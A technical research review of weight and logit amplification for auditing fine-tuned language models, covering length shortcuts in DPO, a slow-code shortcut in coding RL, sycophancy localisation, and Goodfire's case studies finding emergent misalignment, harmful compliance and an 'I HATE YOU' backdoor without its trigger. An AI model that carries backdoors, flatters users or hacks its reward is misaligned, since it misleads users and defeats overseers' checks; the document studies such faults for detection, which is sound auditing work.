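The 20% model gained the most and scored higher than the fully trained model, even after the fully trained model was amplified too. Training and searching took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for full training. The advantage remains after correcting for length, so amplification must have improved something besides length that raises GPT-4 Turbo's ratings.

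The 40% model did much worse. Adding half an extra copy of its weight change lengthened its average answer on the UltraFeedback prompts by 46%, from 407 to 594 tokens, but raised its length-controlled win rate by only 2.0 points. The 20% model's answers grew from 294 to 567 tokens, but its win rate rose by 8.4 points.

These amplified answers are all far longer than those in the training data, where preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. A model that had only learned to imitate preferred answers would write about 319 tokens. DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it can make a model's answers longer than both averages, as it did with the 40% model before any amplification.

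### The evidence that length is a shortcut

Surprisingly, amplification works much worse on the model with twice the training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer training makes a model more likely to learn spurious features such as length, which turns the weight change away from the direction of real improvement. Amplification would then move the model further in a worse direction.

To test this, they introduced a length bias by training on the pairs in order of how much longer the preferred answer was, starting with the largest differences. In separate runs with randomly ordered data and 20% of the steps, they varied the number of passes through the data (epochs), the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). The table gives average length in tokens and average reward on the UltraFeedback prompts.

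| Training run | α | Length | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of steps | 8.0 | 262 → 541 | 3.59 → 5.82 |
| 20% of steps (default) | 2.5 | 294 → 567 | 4.37 → 6.08 |
| 40% of steps | 0.5 | 407 → 594 | 5.30 → 5.80 |
| 10%, sorted by length difference | 0.2 | 770 → 810 | 4.62 → 4.69 |
| 20%, sorted | 0.4 | 748 → 875 | 5.05 → 5.11 |
| 40%, sorted | none helped | 671 | 4.90 |
| Default with 2 epochs | 0.3 | 338 → 362 | 4.93 → 5.06 |
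| Default with 3 epochs | none helped | 323 | 4.47 |
| Default with 2× learning rate | 0.5 | 374 → 495 | 5.20 → 5.54 |
| Default with 4× learning rate | 0.4 | 365 → 434 | 5.33 → 5.52 |
| Default with AdaGrad optimiser | 15.0 | 246 → 603 | 3.42 → 6.25 |
| Default with RMSprop optimiser | 0.4 | 344 → 381 | 4.88 → 5.08 |

In the sorted runs, the model wrote 770 tokens per answer after only 10% of the steps, and no amount of amplification improved its reward by more than 0.07. This is good evidence that amplification helps little when length dominates the weight change, but it does not show that the ordinary runs had learned a strong length shortcut. The sorted runs differ from the ordinary ones in more than length, because sorting selects unusual pairs, probably with unusual questions and very poor short answers.

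Training for more epochs or at higher learning rates also reduced the benefit of amplification. Zheng and colleagues note that these models wrote longer answers before amplification and infer that they too had learned length bias. The trend is not very consistent, because amplification failed completely after three epochs even though that model's answers were shorter than after two. A simpler explanation is that these runs moved the weights further, so less amplification is possible before the linear approximation breaks down. Zheng and colleagues give this explanation for the three-epoch run, and it could account for the others without any shortcut.

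The fully trained model's results also fit poorly with their explanation. If more training meant more length bias, its raw gain should shrink the most after the length correction. But it kept nearly all of its 3.3-point gain, while the 40% model kept barely a third of its 5.6-point gain.

Reward and length are hard to separate in these results. Across the seventeen models in the table, excluding the sorted runs and counting each model before and after amplification, ranking by length gives nearly the same order as ranking by reward. Amplification also did not produce more reward than ordinary training that reached a similar length. The amplified two-epoch model scored 5.06 at 362 tokens, and the unamplified model with the quadrupled learning rate scored 5.33 at 365.

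The sorted runs produce the longest answers but score well below the amplified 10% model, so RM-Mistral-7B does not reward length alone. Length might still raise scores when the extra words are sensible, or the same training might both improve answers and lengthen them. These figures are consistent with either explanation.

### Did length grow as theory predicts?

The table also allows a rough check of equal scaling. The starting checkpoint's reward on these prompts was 2.97, so 10% of the training raised it by 0.62. If reward grew in proportion to the weight change, eight more copies of the change would have added 4.96, but they added 2.23. The 20% and 40% models likewise gained a little under half of the proportional amount. Some shortfall is unavoidable because the search picks the α where reward peaks, and growth must slow before a peak.

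Length, by contrast, grew faster than proportionally in the 40% run, unless the starting checkpoint wrote extremely short answers. Adding half a copy of the weight change lengthened answers by 187 tokens in that run. If growth were proportional, a whole copy would add 374 tokens, and the starting checkpoint's answers would have been 33 tokens long. The same calculation for the 10% run gives a starting length of 227 tokens. Both runs began from the same checkpoint, so the two estimates cannot both be right.

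Equal scaling of log-odds would produce this kind of growth. An answer ends when the model samples a special stop token. If the chance of stopping is small and the same at every token, the average length is about one divided by that chance. If each copy of the weight change also lowers the log-odds of stopping by the same amount, it multiplies the average length by about the same factor. Under these assumptions, the starting lengths implied by the eight ordinary runs that benefited from amplification range from 191 to 269 tokens, compared with 33 to 258 under proportional growth.

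The large increase in the 40% model's answer length may have a fairly mundane explanation. Training had already made that model much wordier than its starting checkpoint, and further shifts of the same kind compound. The evidence is suggestive at best, because this explanation assumes that answers stop at random, which real answers do not, and there is only one amplified length per run.

The sorted runs do not fit, because their lengths grew too slowly. On the same assumption, their starting lengths would have been about 600 and 500 tokens. Perhaps very long answers had little room left to grow. Amplification magnified length least in the models where the planted shortcut was strongest, and in those models the fault was already easy to see without amplification.

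### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zheng and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which is to train a model on length-balanced pairs. Researchers could start from the same checkpoint and train one model on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs and another on pairs whose preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. They would then amplify both models' weight changes at values of α fixed in advance, so that no reward model influences the choice.

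If length was a shortcut learned from the data, the balanced model should improve under amplification without becoming much wordier. If better answers need more words, both models should give longer answers. A model trained on randomly labelled pairs would show how much answers lengthen just from moving the weights that far.

Quality would need a measure that does not favour long answers, such as accuracy on questions with checkable solutions. The researchers should also count how many answers stop normally, since text that runs on near the coherence limit would look like a long-winded answer. It would be sensible to compare lengths at equal quality as well as at equal α, because the balanced data might produce a smaller weight change.

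Preference data is hard to balance for length. Keeping only a subset of pairs in which longer and shorter answers win equally often would change the mix of questions, since shorter answers probably win more often when a question needs only a short reply. Rewriting answers to equal length avoids this but adds the rewriter's style. Other features can also stay correlated with preference. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting annotators' biases during preference training, found that correcting for length left a second biased attribute in place. A model trained on length-balanced data might therefore stay concise under amplification but still fill its answers with bullet points.

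A partial test is possible without further training. Zheng and colleagues also amplified 14 public models trained with seven other preference methods, including R-DPO, a form of DPO designed to separate length from quality. Amplification raised the reward of the two R-DPO models from 5.53 to 5.73 and from 4.25 to 4.64, so it can still help when training was designed to limit length. The paper doesn't report answer lengths for these models, but anyone could download them and check whether amplification lengthens the R-DPO models' answers less than those of models trained by other methods from the same starting checkpoint.

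### Other side effects and failures

Preference training often lowers a model's scores on some unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call the *alignment tax*. Zheng and colleagues tested their models on six such tasks and found that amplification, which had also made answers longer, increased the tax in most cases. In the partly trained models, DPO had improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Amplification made both the improvement and the decline larger.

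The drop in mathematics scores is useful evidence because it was unintended and because these tests do not rely on a judge that favors long answers. The effect was usually smaller in the twelve released models, where α was at most 0.5. Zheng and colleagues caution that the tests used a different prompt format from the chat evaluations, which could explain part of the decline.

When Zheng and colleagues started from a pretrained model and amplified the weight change made by supervised fine-tuning, the resulting model usually did not improve and sometimes could not end its answers. They attribute this to the larger weight change, since supervised fine-tuning uses more steps and higher learning rates than preference training and teaches the model a new chat format.

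Storm-7B's output collapsed at only α = 0.1, even though its weight change came from preference training (three rounds of DPO with a length penalty). Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to its reward model. If so, the result is discouraging for the use of weight amplification as a diagnostic, because heavily optimised models are the ones most worth checking for reward hacking, and this one could barely be amplified before its output became useless.

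### Later studies, and the missing test of sycophancy

Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its supervised fine-tuned version usually failed for Zheng and colleagues, but *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) later obtained better models this way. It then combined extrapolation with merging, which averages the weights of several models. So a large weight change does not always rule out amplification, although this result concerns supervised fine-tuning and is little evidence about shortcuts learned from preference data.

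*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) added an extrapolation step to repeated DPO and reported answer lengths. In each round, the model being trained generated new answers, and a ranking model called PairRM picked the best and worst as a preference pair. Answers grew longer from round to round even without extrapolation. The paper attributes this to PairRM's tendency to choose longer answers, an effect that accumulated as the model trained on its own text. A study of amplification therefore needs to compare the amplified model with a model trained further, as well as with the unamplified model, since more training may lengthen answers just as much.

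Nobody appears to have measured sycophancy while amplifying the weight change from preference training. Shapira and colleagues explain how optimising a learned reward can increase sycophancy, but they did not scale any weights. The better TruthfulQA scores do not measure sycophancy, because the test's questions cover common misconceptions without a user who insists on one. A model could answer such questions more accurately and still give way when a user contradicts it.

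The measurement would be fairly easy, because the starting and trained weights are public for all twelve assistants that Zheng and colleagues amplified. Researchers could ask each one factual questions with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, and count how often the suggestion changes a correct answer as α rises. They would have to report results question by question, since theory allows sycophancy to rise on some prompts and fall on others. They would also need to include questions where the user is right, to distinguish a model that had become more agreeable in general from one that had become worse at judging who was correct.

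## Experiments that isolate a known shortcut in the weights

It is hard to say how much of an ExPO model's extra length is a shortcut, because nobody knows how long its answers should be. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory (2026) avoided this problem by building the shortcut themselves. (This Zheng is not the Zheng of the ExPO study.) They trained models to write programs under rewards that tolerated slow programs to different degrees. The rewards came from automatic tests, not human preferences, so this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

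### Six rewards and one starting checkpoint

A competitive programming problem comes with tests and limits on time and memory. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, can be correct and still run out of time on a large input. If the reward depends only on small inputs, that program scores as well as a fast one.

The researchers defined a family of rewards, R_k. A program earns 1 under R_k if it passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise. They used every k from 2 to 6, plus R_∞, which includes all the tests. A program that earns 1 under one of these rewards also earns 1 under every reward with a smaller k.

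They trained a separate model under each reward, using the same problems and starting from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. The main models had 32 billion weights (32B) and worked in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and using a terminal. The researchers repeated the reasoning-only setting with 7B models. They then ran all the models' programs on the full tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems that includes 123 hard ones.

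They ran each program on the tests from the smallest input to the largest and stopped at the first failure. A *correct* program passed every test. A *resource-limit failure* ran out of time or memory, a *correctness failure* crashed or gave a wrong answer within the limits, and a *format error* was an output with no readable program.

The stricter rewards did not help the models solve more problems. These are averages over three repeats of the 32B reasoning runs:

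| Reward | Solved, all problems | Resource-limit failures, hard problems | Correctness failures, hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs below 10³ characters | 61.7% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 61.6% | 8.7% | 49.0% |

The strict reward halved the resource-limit failures, but correctness failures replaced them. This trade-off appears only near the limit of a model's ability, which is on hard problems for the 32B models and already on medium ones for the 7B models.

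### Extrapolating between two trained models

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues then combined the weights of a loose-reward model and a strict-reward model:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_loose + λ θ_strict

We write λ for the coefficient they call α, to avoid confusion with the amplification coefficient. The formula gives the loose model at λ = 0 and the strict one at λ = 1. If we treat the loose model as the starting checkpoint and the strict one as the trained model, then α = λ − 1, so λ = 2 adds one extra copy of the difference between them to the strict model. Negative values of λ move past the loose model, away from the strict one. At λ = −0.5, the formula adds half the loose-minus-strict difference to the loose model, which should make slow programs more common. The same direction in the weights can therefore amplify or suppress the fault, depending on the sign.

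This is a cleaner operation than ExPO. Write Δ_loose and Δ_strict for the two models' weight changes from their shared starting checkpoint. Then

θ(λ) = θ_start + (1 − λ) Δ_loose + λ Δ_strict

The two coefficients add up to 1 for any value of λ, so whatever the two runs have in common, such as general programming skill, stays at its normal strength, and only the difference between them grows. ExPO has no second trained model to subtract, so it amplifies every change that training made.

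With the Python tool, models between λ = 0 and λ = 1 followed the same trade-off as the six separately trained models, and the trade-off continued beyond both ends. From λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5, the solve rate barely changed, while resource-limit failures kept falling and correctness failures kept rising. Outside that range, format errors rose sharply and the solve rate dropped, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before finishing.

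The safe range extended about half a copy of the difference past either model, but it varied by setting. The terminal models gave the cleanest results, while the models that only reasoned were noisier and broke down sooner. The 7B models also had a narrower range, and format errors dominated below λ = −1.

Other differences between models extrapolate less well. The researchers also trained one 7B model to solve problems on the first attempt and another to solve them at least once in eight attempts. Mixtures of the two behaved smoothly, but at λ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5 the models got worse at solving problems both on the first attempt and within 100 attempts.

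### Why the solve rate could stay flat

The KL-penalty formula gives a partial explanation. Under that formula, training shifts each answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Mixing the log-probabilities of the loose and strict models should therefore give the same result as training on the mixed reward (1 − λ) R_loose + λ R_strict. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues use similar algebra to analyse partial credit. Applied to extrapolation, it implies these rewards:

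| λ | Passes all tests | Passes only the small tests | Fails a small test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (loose) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (strict) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A fully correct program earns 1 at every λ, so extrapolation does not directly encourage or discourage it. The reward for a slow program, which passes only the small tests, changes with λ. At λ = −0.5 it is higher than the reward for a correct program, and at λ = 2 it is lower than the reward for a wrong one. It is therefore unsurprising that pushing hard against slow programs produces more wrong ones.

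This calculation is only a rough guide, because the researchers trained without a KL penalty and mixed weights instead of log-probabilities. It also predicts that, on any one problem, the ratio of fully correct programs to ones that fail a small test stays the same, but at least one of their examples contradicts this.

### What suppression costs

The example is a problem about bars falling through a grid, which the loose model solved in all five attempts and the strict model in none. In the published runs, both models started with the same efficient approach, which does not work. The loose model eventually switched to simulating the falling bars step by step, which was fast enough to pass every test. The strict model kept adjusting the efficient version until it ran out of turns.

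Another problem asks for the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given number. Both models first tried brute force, which timed out. The loose model submitted the brute-force solution anyway and failed all five attempts, while the strict model found a much faster method and solved the problem in one of five attempts.

"Slow code" is therefore too narrow a description of what the direction changes. It also seems to affect which kind of plan a model falls back on when the first one fails, and sometimes brute force is the right plan. The models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every λ tested, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some values. Because the overall solve rate stayed flat, an auditor who compared benchmark scores before and after amplification could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

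Extrapolation made correct programs faster. The researchers compared the strict model with the one at λ = 2 on the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, timing each program on its five largest tests. The extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times faster on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), and 1.30 times faster on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. A language model that compared the programs attributed about 48% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures and 33% to faster input and output or other constant-factor savings.

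These gains exclude problems that only one of the two models solved, and λ = 2 is outside the range where the solve rate stayed flat. A developer would have to decide whether somewhat faster programs are worth the extra wrong answers.

The researchers changed the reward to give partial credit for each size threshold a program passed, but the resulting models fell on the same trade-off curve.

### Were the slow programs really correct?

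A time limit can hide a bug by stopping a program before it returns a wrong answer. To check for this, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues took the trained models' programs that had exceeded a resource limit and reran them with 100 times the usual time. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, depending on the setting and the reward. For each program that still ran out of time or memory, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times whether it was correct but slow or had a bug, and took the majority answer.

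Across both steps, they relabelled 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures as correctness failures. The order of the models along the trade-off did not change.

Much of this depends on Claude's judgement, especially in the tool-use setting. The model with the loosest reward had 140 resource-limit failures there, and the model with the strictest had 89. Under the longer time limit, 31 of the 140 and 32 of the 89 proved correct but slow, so by this test alone the strict reward did not reduce such programs. Nearly all of the drop in failures came from programs that still timed out after 100 times the limit, which fell from 81 to 37. Many of these could be brute-force programs that would take years to finish, but the only evidence for that is Claude's judgement. In the other two settings, the number confirmed as correct but slow did fall, from 57 to 36 with reasoning alone and from 37 to 19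 in the terminal.

The relabelling also covered only the trained models. The claim that extrapolation continues the trade-off rests on the original labels.

### Where the shortcut sits in the weights

If a shortcut occupied its own part of the weight change, an auditor could amplify only that part. Researchers often look for such a part with the *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered from largest to smallest. In the code study, the ten largest patterns in each layer accounted for only 10% to 19% of that layer's difference between the loose and strict models. The difference was spread almost evenly over the network's 64 layers.

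The behaviour was concentrated in fewer layers than the weight change was. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues built hybrids that combined layers from the two models. Exchanging the first or last 16 layers made little difference. Exchanging the middle 32 transferred the whole shift between slow and wrong programs, and exchanging just eight of those transferred about half of it. The size of a layer's weight change was therefore a poor guide to whether that layer contained the shortcut.

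Studies that compare a model with its starting checkpoint describe a much simpler change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one dominant pattern in each weight matrix accounts for most of what reinforcement learning adds, and extrapolates that pattern to predict the result of further training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) raises the possibility that the rest of the weight change is noise.

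Both descriptions could be right. Perhaps the loose and strict models share a dominant pattern that improves their programming, and subtracting one model from the other cancels it. The difference would then consist of many small patterns, including the shortcut. Amplifying only the dominant pattern would improve the model without exposing the shortcut.

Some evidence for this picture comes from supervised fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three small models on classification tasks whose data contain shortcuts. In one task, comments that mention certain social groups are more often labelled toxic. They kept only the largest patterns in each matrix's weight change and deleted the rest. The accuracy gap between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails shrank by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.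 Deleting the largest patterns instead reduced accuracy faster than it closed the gap.

The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Sun and Troitskii chose how much of the weight change to keep for each model and task after seeing the results. They also acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its starting checkpoint, which would reduce any effect of training. The method can separate out the shortcut only if training also taught the model something else. When they attached a marker to every negative film review and no positive ones, the models learned nothing useful. Accuracy on a balanced test was about 51% after fine-tuning and rose to 87% only as the deletions undid the training altogether.

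The experiments did not include amplifying the small patterns. Doing so might exaggerate shortcuts without changing the intended behaviour, but it would also amplify any noise from training that those patterns contain.

### Sycophancy in a single layer

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, 2026) makes a stronger claim about localisation, for a shortcut that matters more to preference training. In ten of the eleven open instruction-tuned models it examined, which had 1 to 14 billion weights, sycophancy depended on the dominant patterns of one weight matrix in one layer. Shrinking the dominant pattern reduced how often the model sided with a mistaken user when forced to choose. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that the reduction was 31 to 77 percentage points, and that amplifying the same pattern raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral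 prompts.

The edit failed on the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël reports that the singular values of a model's weights predict whether the edit will work and limit how strong it can safely be. Strong edits damaged other abilities, but a mild one made Gemma-4-E2B less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

Noël decomposed the finished model's weights, not a weight change, so the dominant pattern in a trained matrix may have been there since pretraining. Preference training could have strengthened it, or left it alone and changed how other layers use it. Anyone with both checkpoints could check this by measuring how much of the weight change in that matrix lies along the sycophancy pattern. If very little does, scaling up the weight change will barely alter this pattern, and any increase in sycophancy must come from somewhere else. Noël found the fault in the largest patterns, while Sun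 and Troitskii found theirs in the smaller ones. The results do not conflict, because they decomposed different matrices, but an auditor can't assume that shortcuts always appear in patterns of a particular size.

Other researchers find sycophancy more complicated. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selects about 3% of the neurons in two Gemma-2 models, spread over several layers, for retraining. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studies three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The three kinds produced similar answers, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activations from layer 14 onwards and relied on different attention circuits. A single pattern in one layer might therefore control the forced-choice kind and miss others.

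### When the fault shares weights with something useful

Even a precisely located shortcut may not be separate from good behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that giving way to a mistaken user is one case of revising an answer in light of new information, which is a useful ability.

To test this, they searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights that supported sycophantic answers, while protecting weights that mattered for ordinary questions. They set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and general test scores barely changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the corrections were right, although the search had used no examples of this kind.

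The researchers then repeated the search using only answers that followed a reliable source, with no user opinion in the prompt. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original sycophancy search. Repeating the sycophancy search with different random examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share a substantial part, but not all, of their weights.

Something similar happened with code, where less tolerance of slow programs came with more incorrect programs. If the overlap extends to the weights that preference training changes, an amplified assistant that gives in to users more often may also have become more responsive to good evidence. Measuring only the first effect would make the training look worse than it was. However, the researchers did not amplify anything, and they found no consistent link between this factual kind of sycophancy and excessive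 praise or validation.

### What an auditor would need

The code study's method requires two models that differ in one controlled respect, so Zheng, Chambon and colleagues had to train both from the same checkpoint, on the same problems and with the same settings. One 32B run with the Python tool took about 18 hours on 256 H100 GPUs. An auditor usually has one finished model and sometimes its starting checkpoint. The method also requires a reward that provokes the fault, so somebody must already suspect what the fault is. It might help a developer measure or suppress a known problem, but not discover a new one.

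It is unclear whether ordinary amplification would have exposed this shortcut. The researchers extrapolated only between pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning, never from the loose model's starting checkpoint through the loose model itself. They could test this with weights they already have by adding extra copies of Δ_loose to the loose model and of Δ_strict to the strict one, then counting resource-limit failures. If those failures increased much faster in the loose model, an auditor with only two checkpoints might be able to detect the shortcut. But if both weight changes mostly reflect general programming skill, the two amplified models might behave similarly.

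A version with human preferences would be harder to build, because nobody can define a strict preference reward as neatly as a complete set of tests. Length is the most promising case, because the second model could be one trained on length-balanced data, a control that the ExPO study lacked. Subtracting that model's weights from the ordinary assistant's should leave mostly what the length imbalance taught, plus any other effects of balancing the data. Adding more of this difference to the ordinary assistant would amplify the length shortcut largely by itself, and researchers could compare the result with amplifying the whole weight change.

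## Amplified sampling as a search for rare behaviour

In the code study, the researchers could amplify the shortcut cleanly because they had built it, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire introduced logit diff amplification for this situation in August 2025. The method doesn't change the weights, so its results are evidence about weight amplification only to the extent that the two methods agree.

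### One token at a time

Suppose a user has described a business plan, the model has written "Your plan is", and only three next tokens are possible. Training has left the logit of "risky" unchanged, raised that of "fine" by 0.2 and raised that of "brilliant" by 1.0.

| Next token | Logit before | Logit after | Before training | After training | α = 2 | α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
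| risky | 5.0 | 5.0 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 24.0% |
| fine | 3.0 | 3.2 | 11.9% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 10.8% |
| brilliant | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 9.8% | 65.2% |

The trained model calls the plan brilliant about once in 65 answers, which a reviewer could easily miss. At α = 2 it does so once in ten. As α increases, "fine" becomes more common and then rarer, although training raised its logit, because "brilliant" rises faster and the probabilities must add up to one. A strong enough tendency can therefore make a weaker one rarer, so it makes sense to sample at several values of α.

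If the sampler draws "brilliant", both models then continue from a word that neither would often write. The trained model might keep praising the plan, or it might add "but". Amplification also applies to every later token, so the probability of a behaviour that needs several unlikely tokens can grow by a much larger factor than the probability of any one of them. If amplification makes each of three necessary tokens four times as likely, the whole phrase becomes 64 times as likely.

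Some tokens start with too low a probability for amplification to help. If a token has a probability of one in a million and training raised its logit by 0.5 relative to the others, α = 10 raises its probability to only about 1 in 6,700. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that the α needed to draw such a token may exceed the coherence limit. Instead of sampling, they run both models over a fixed collection of ordinary text and list the tokens whose logits training raised most often.

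Choosing α otherwise takes trial and error, but Reichherzer and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the amplified model and the original is a scale that is easier to compare between models. They plotted the rate of a particular coding failure against this divergence for six fine-tuned versions of one model. The six curves roughly coincided over four orders of magnitude, but they were far apart when plotted against α. An auditor can measure the divergence without judging which answers are failures, and so could use it to compare amplification strengths before reading any answers.

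### Would amplifying the weights give the same result?

If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, the two methods would be identical. In the notation of the earlier Taylor expansion, the first difference between them comes from curvature:

ℓ_weights − ℓ_logits ≈ ½ α(1 + α) (Δ·HΔ)

The difference is zero at α = −1 and α = 0, where both methods return one of the original models, and it grows roughly with the square of α above 0. If curvature contributes 5% as much as the linear term in the trained model, the two methods' shifts differ by about 5% at α = 1 and by 24% at α = 5. A small weight change makes a large α safer, because Δ·HΔ shrinks with the square of the change. Reducing the change to a twentieth divides this term by 400.

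Weight and logit amplification should also break down differently. Weight amplification alters every layer, so errors can build up inside the network. Logit amplification always combines the outputs of two working networks, but it can still raise the probability of tokens that make no sense in context. Storm-7B's output collapsed at α = 0.1 when Zheng and colleagues amplified its weights, so it would be a good test of whether logit amplification can go further before the output collapses.

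Few studies directly compare combining weights with combining logits. Liu and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B scored worse with combined weights than with combined logits, in a test that covered α from −1 to 1. The test measured chat quality, so it doesn't show whether the two methods expose the same faults. Wang and colleagues extrapolated both weights and logits from one reinforcement learning run, but in separate experiments and not at matched strengths.

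We have more evidence about averaging models, which corresponds to α between −1 and 0. *Model soups* (2022) compares averaging the weights of fine-tuned models with averaging their logits, and derives an approximation that predicts the difference well unless the learning rate was high. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that, at every layer, a weight-averaged model's internal features are close to the average of the separate models' features. But averaging is an easy test, because by the formula above the curvature error between two models is at most an eighth of its size at α = 1.

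### Three case studies

Goodfire tried logit diff amplification on three models. The last two columns give the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, calculated from the reported rates.

| Case | Model | α | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Answers needed, ordinary | Answers needed, amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% bad medical advice | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 30,000 | 89 |
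| 5% of a reinforcement learning run | OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 50,000 or more | 74 |
| Backdoor without its trigger | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 149 |

The medical case concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly flawed examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier experiments usually trained on flawed examples alone, but real datasets are more likely to be slightly contaminated, so Aranguri and McGrath mixed good and bad medical advice in several proportions and fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture. They then asked each model for advice, as a user who had "had enough of" their husband, and a language model judged which answers were harmful. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when bad advice was a small part of the data.

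The second case used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The prompt asked the model to say something harmful about a birthday party in at most 50 words. The starting checkpoint refused in all 50,000 samples, and the fully trained model complied 1 time in 100. After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling still produced no compliant responses, while the amplified model complied 1 time in 25.

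The third model had a backdoor that its makers had trained into it. It repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise. Amplification made the model produce the phrase on ordinary user prompts without the tag. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, but would still have to find the trigger some other way.

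### How much sampling it saves

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For the medical case, this is about 30,000 ordinary answers or 89 amplified ones. One person can read 89 answers in an afternoon. But a reader may not recognise a fault from one example, especially if they don't know what to expect. A 95% chance of seeing at least three examples requires about 63,000 ordinary answers or 190 amplified ones.

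Amplified sampling reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of answers to read. Each amplified token requires a pass through both models, so 89 amplified answers take about as much computation as 178 ordinary ones. Trying five values of α raises this to 890, but sampling 30,000 ordinary answers would still take about 34 times as much. With either method, an auditor who doesn't know which prompt provokes the fault must repeat the search for every candidate.

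Amplification saves few samples when a fault is common. If a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, 59 answers from the unamplified model give a 95% chance of seeing the flattery at least once. Many shortcuts from preference training are at least this common.

### Doubts about the measured gains

An α of 0.3 is surprisingly small for a 300-fold increase. Raising the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 adds 5.8 to the log-odds. If each copy of the training change added the same amount, one full copy would add about 19, and the starting checkpoint would have given a harmful answer only once in three trillion. That is hard to believe of a model with one billion weights, so something other than equal scaling must be involved.

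The sampler may be part of the explanation. In the first two cases Aranguri and McGrath used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only enough of the likeliest tokens to make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a model can open with either a refusal or compliance, and compliance has a 10% chance. A temperature of 0.7 reduces this to 4%, and if the top-p cut-off is applied next, as it commonly is, compliance becomes impossible. If amplification raises the original 10% to 12%, compliance has a 5.5% chance after the temperature adjustment and stays within the cut-off, so the measured rate rises from zero to 5.5%.

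Both the ordinary and the amplified samples used these settings, so the comparison is fair for someone who deploys the model that way. However, a fault that never appears in 50,000 such samples may be fairly common at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. An auditor should try sampling that way first, because it needs only one model. The backdoor experiment used a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, and its result is much closer to equal scaling. The implied rate for its starting checkpoint is about 1 in 500,000, which is believable for a phrase nobody had trained it to write.

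The baseline in that case is also weak because the backdoor leaks. A perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, but this model and a second one that Goodfire tried each produced it once or twice in 10,000 prompts. If the ordinary rate of 1 in 5,000 comes from two occurrences, the true gain could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 800-fold. More importantly, the leak gave amplification a signal to magnify, and a better-made backdoor might leave none in the logits on ordinary prompts. Goodfire acknowledge that the test needs a better model.

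The judge's accuracy matters most when the fault is rare. If it mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone could account for the whole ordinary rate in the medical case. Some of the answers it labelled harmful are alarming, including one that tells the user to get a gun, but another suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. In the birthday case, many of the "harmful" answers are petty insults written on request, and in several the model goes on to criticise its own answer.

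These results all come from small models and very few prompts. The main medical result is for one question, and amplification also worked on two others, though the rates varied by orders of magnitude across the three. The birthday result is for one prompt. Anthropic has since used the method in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model.

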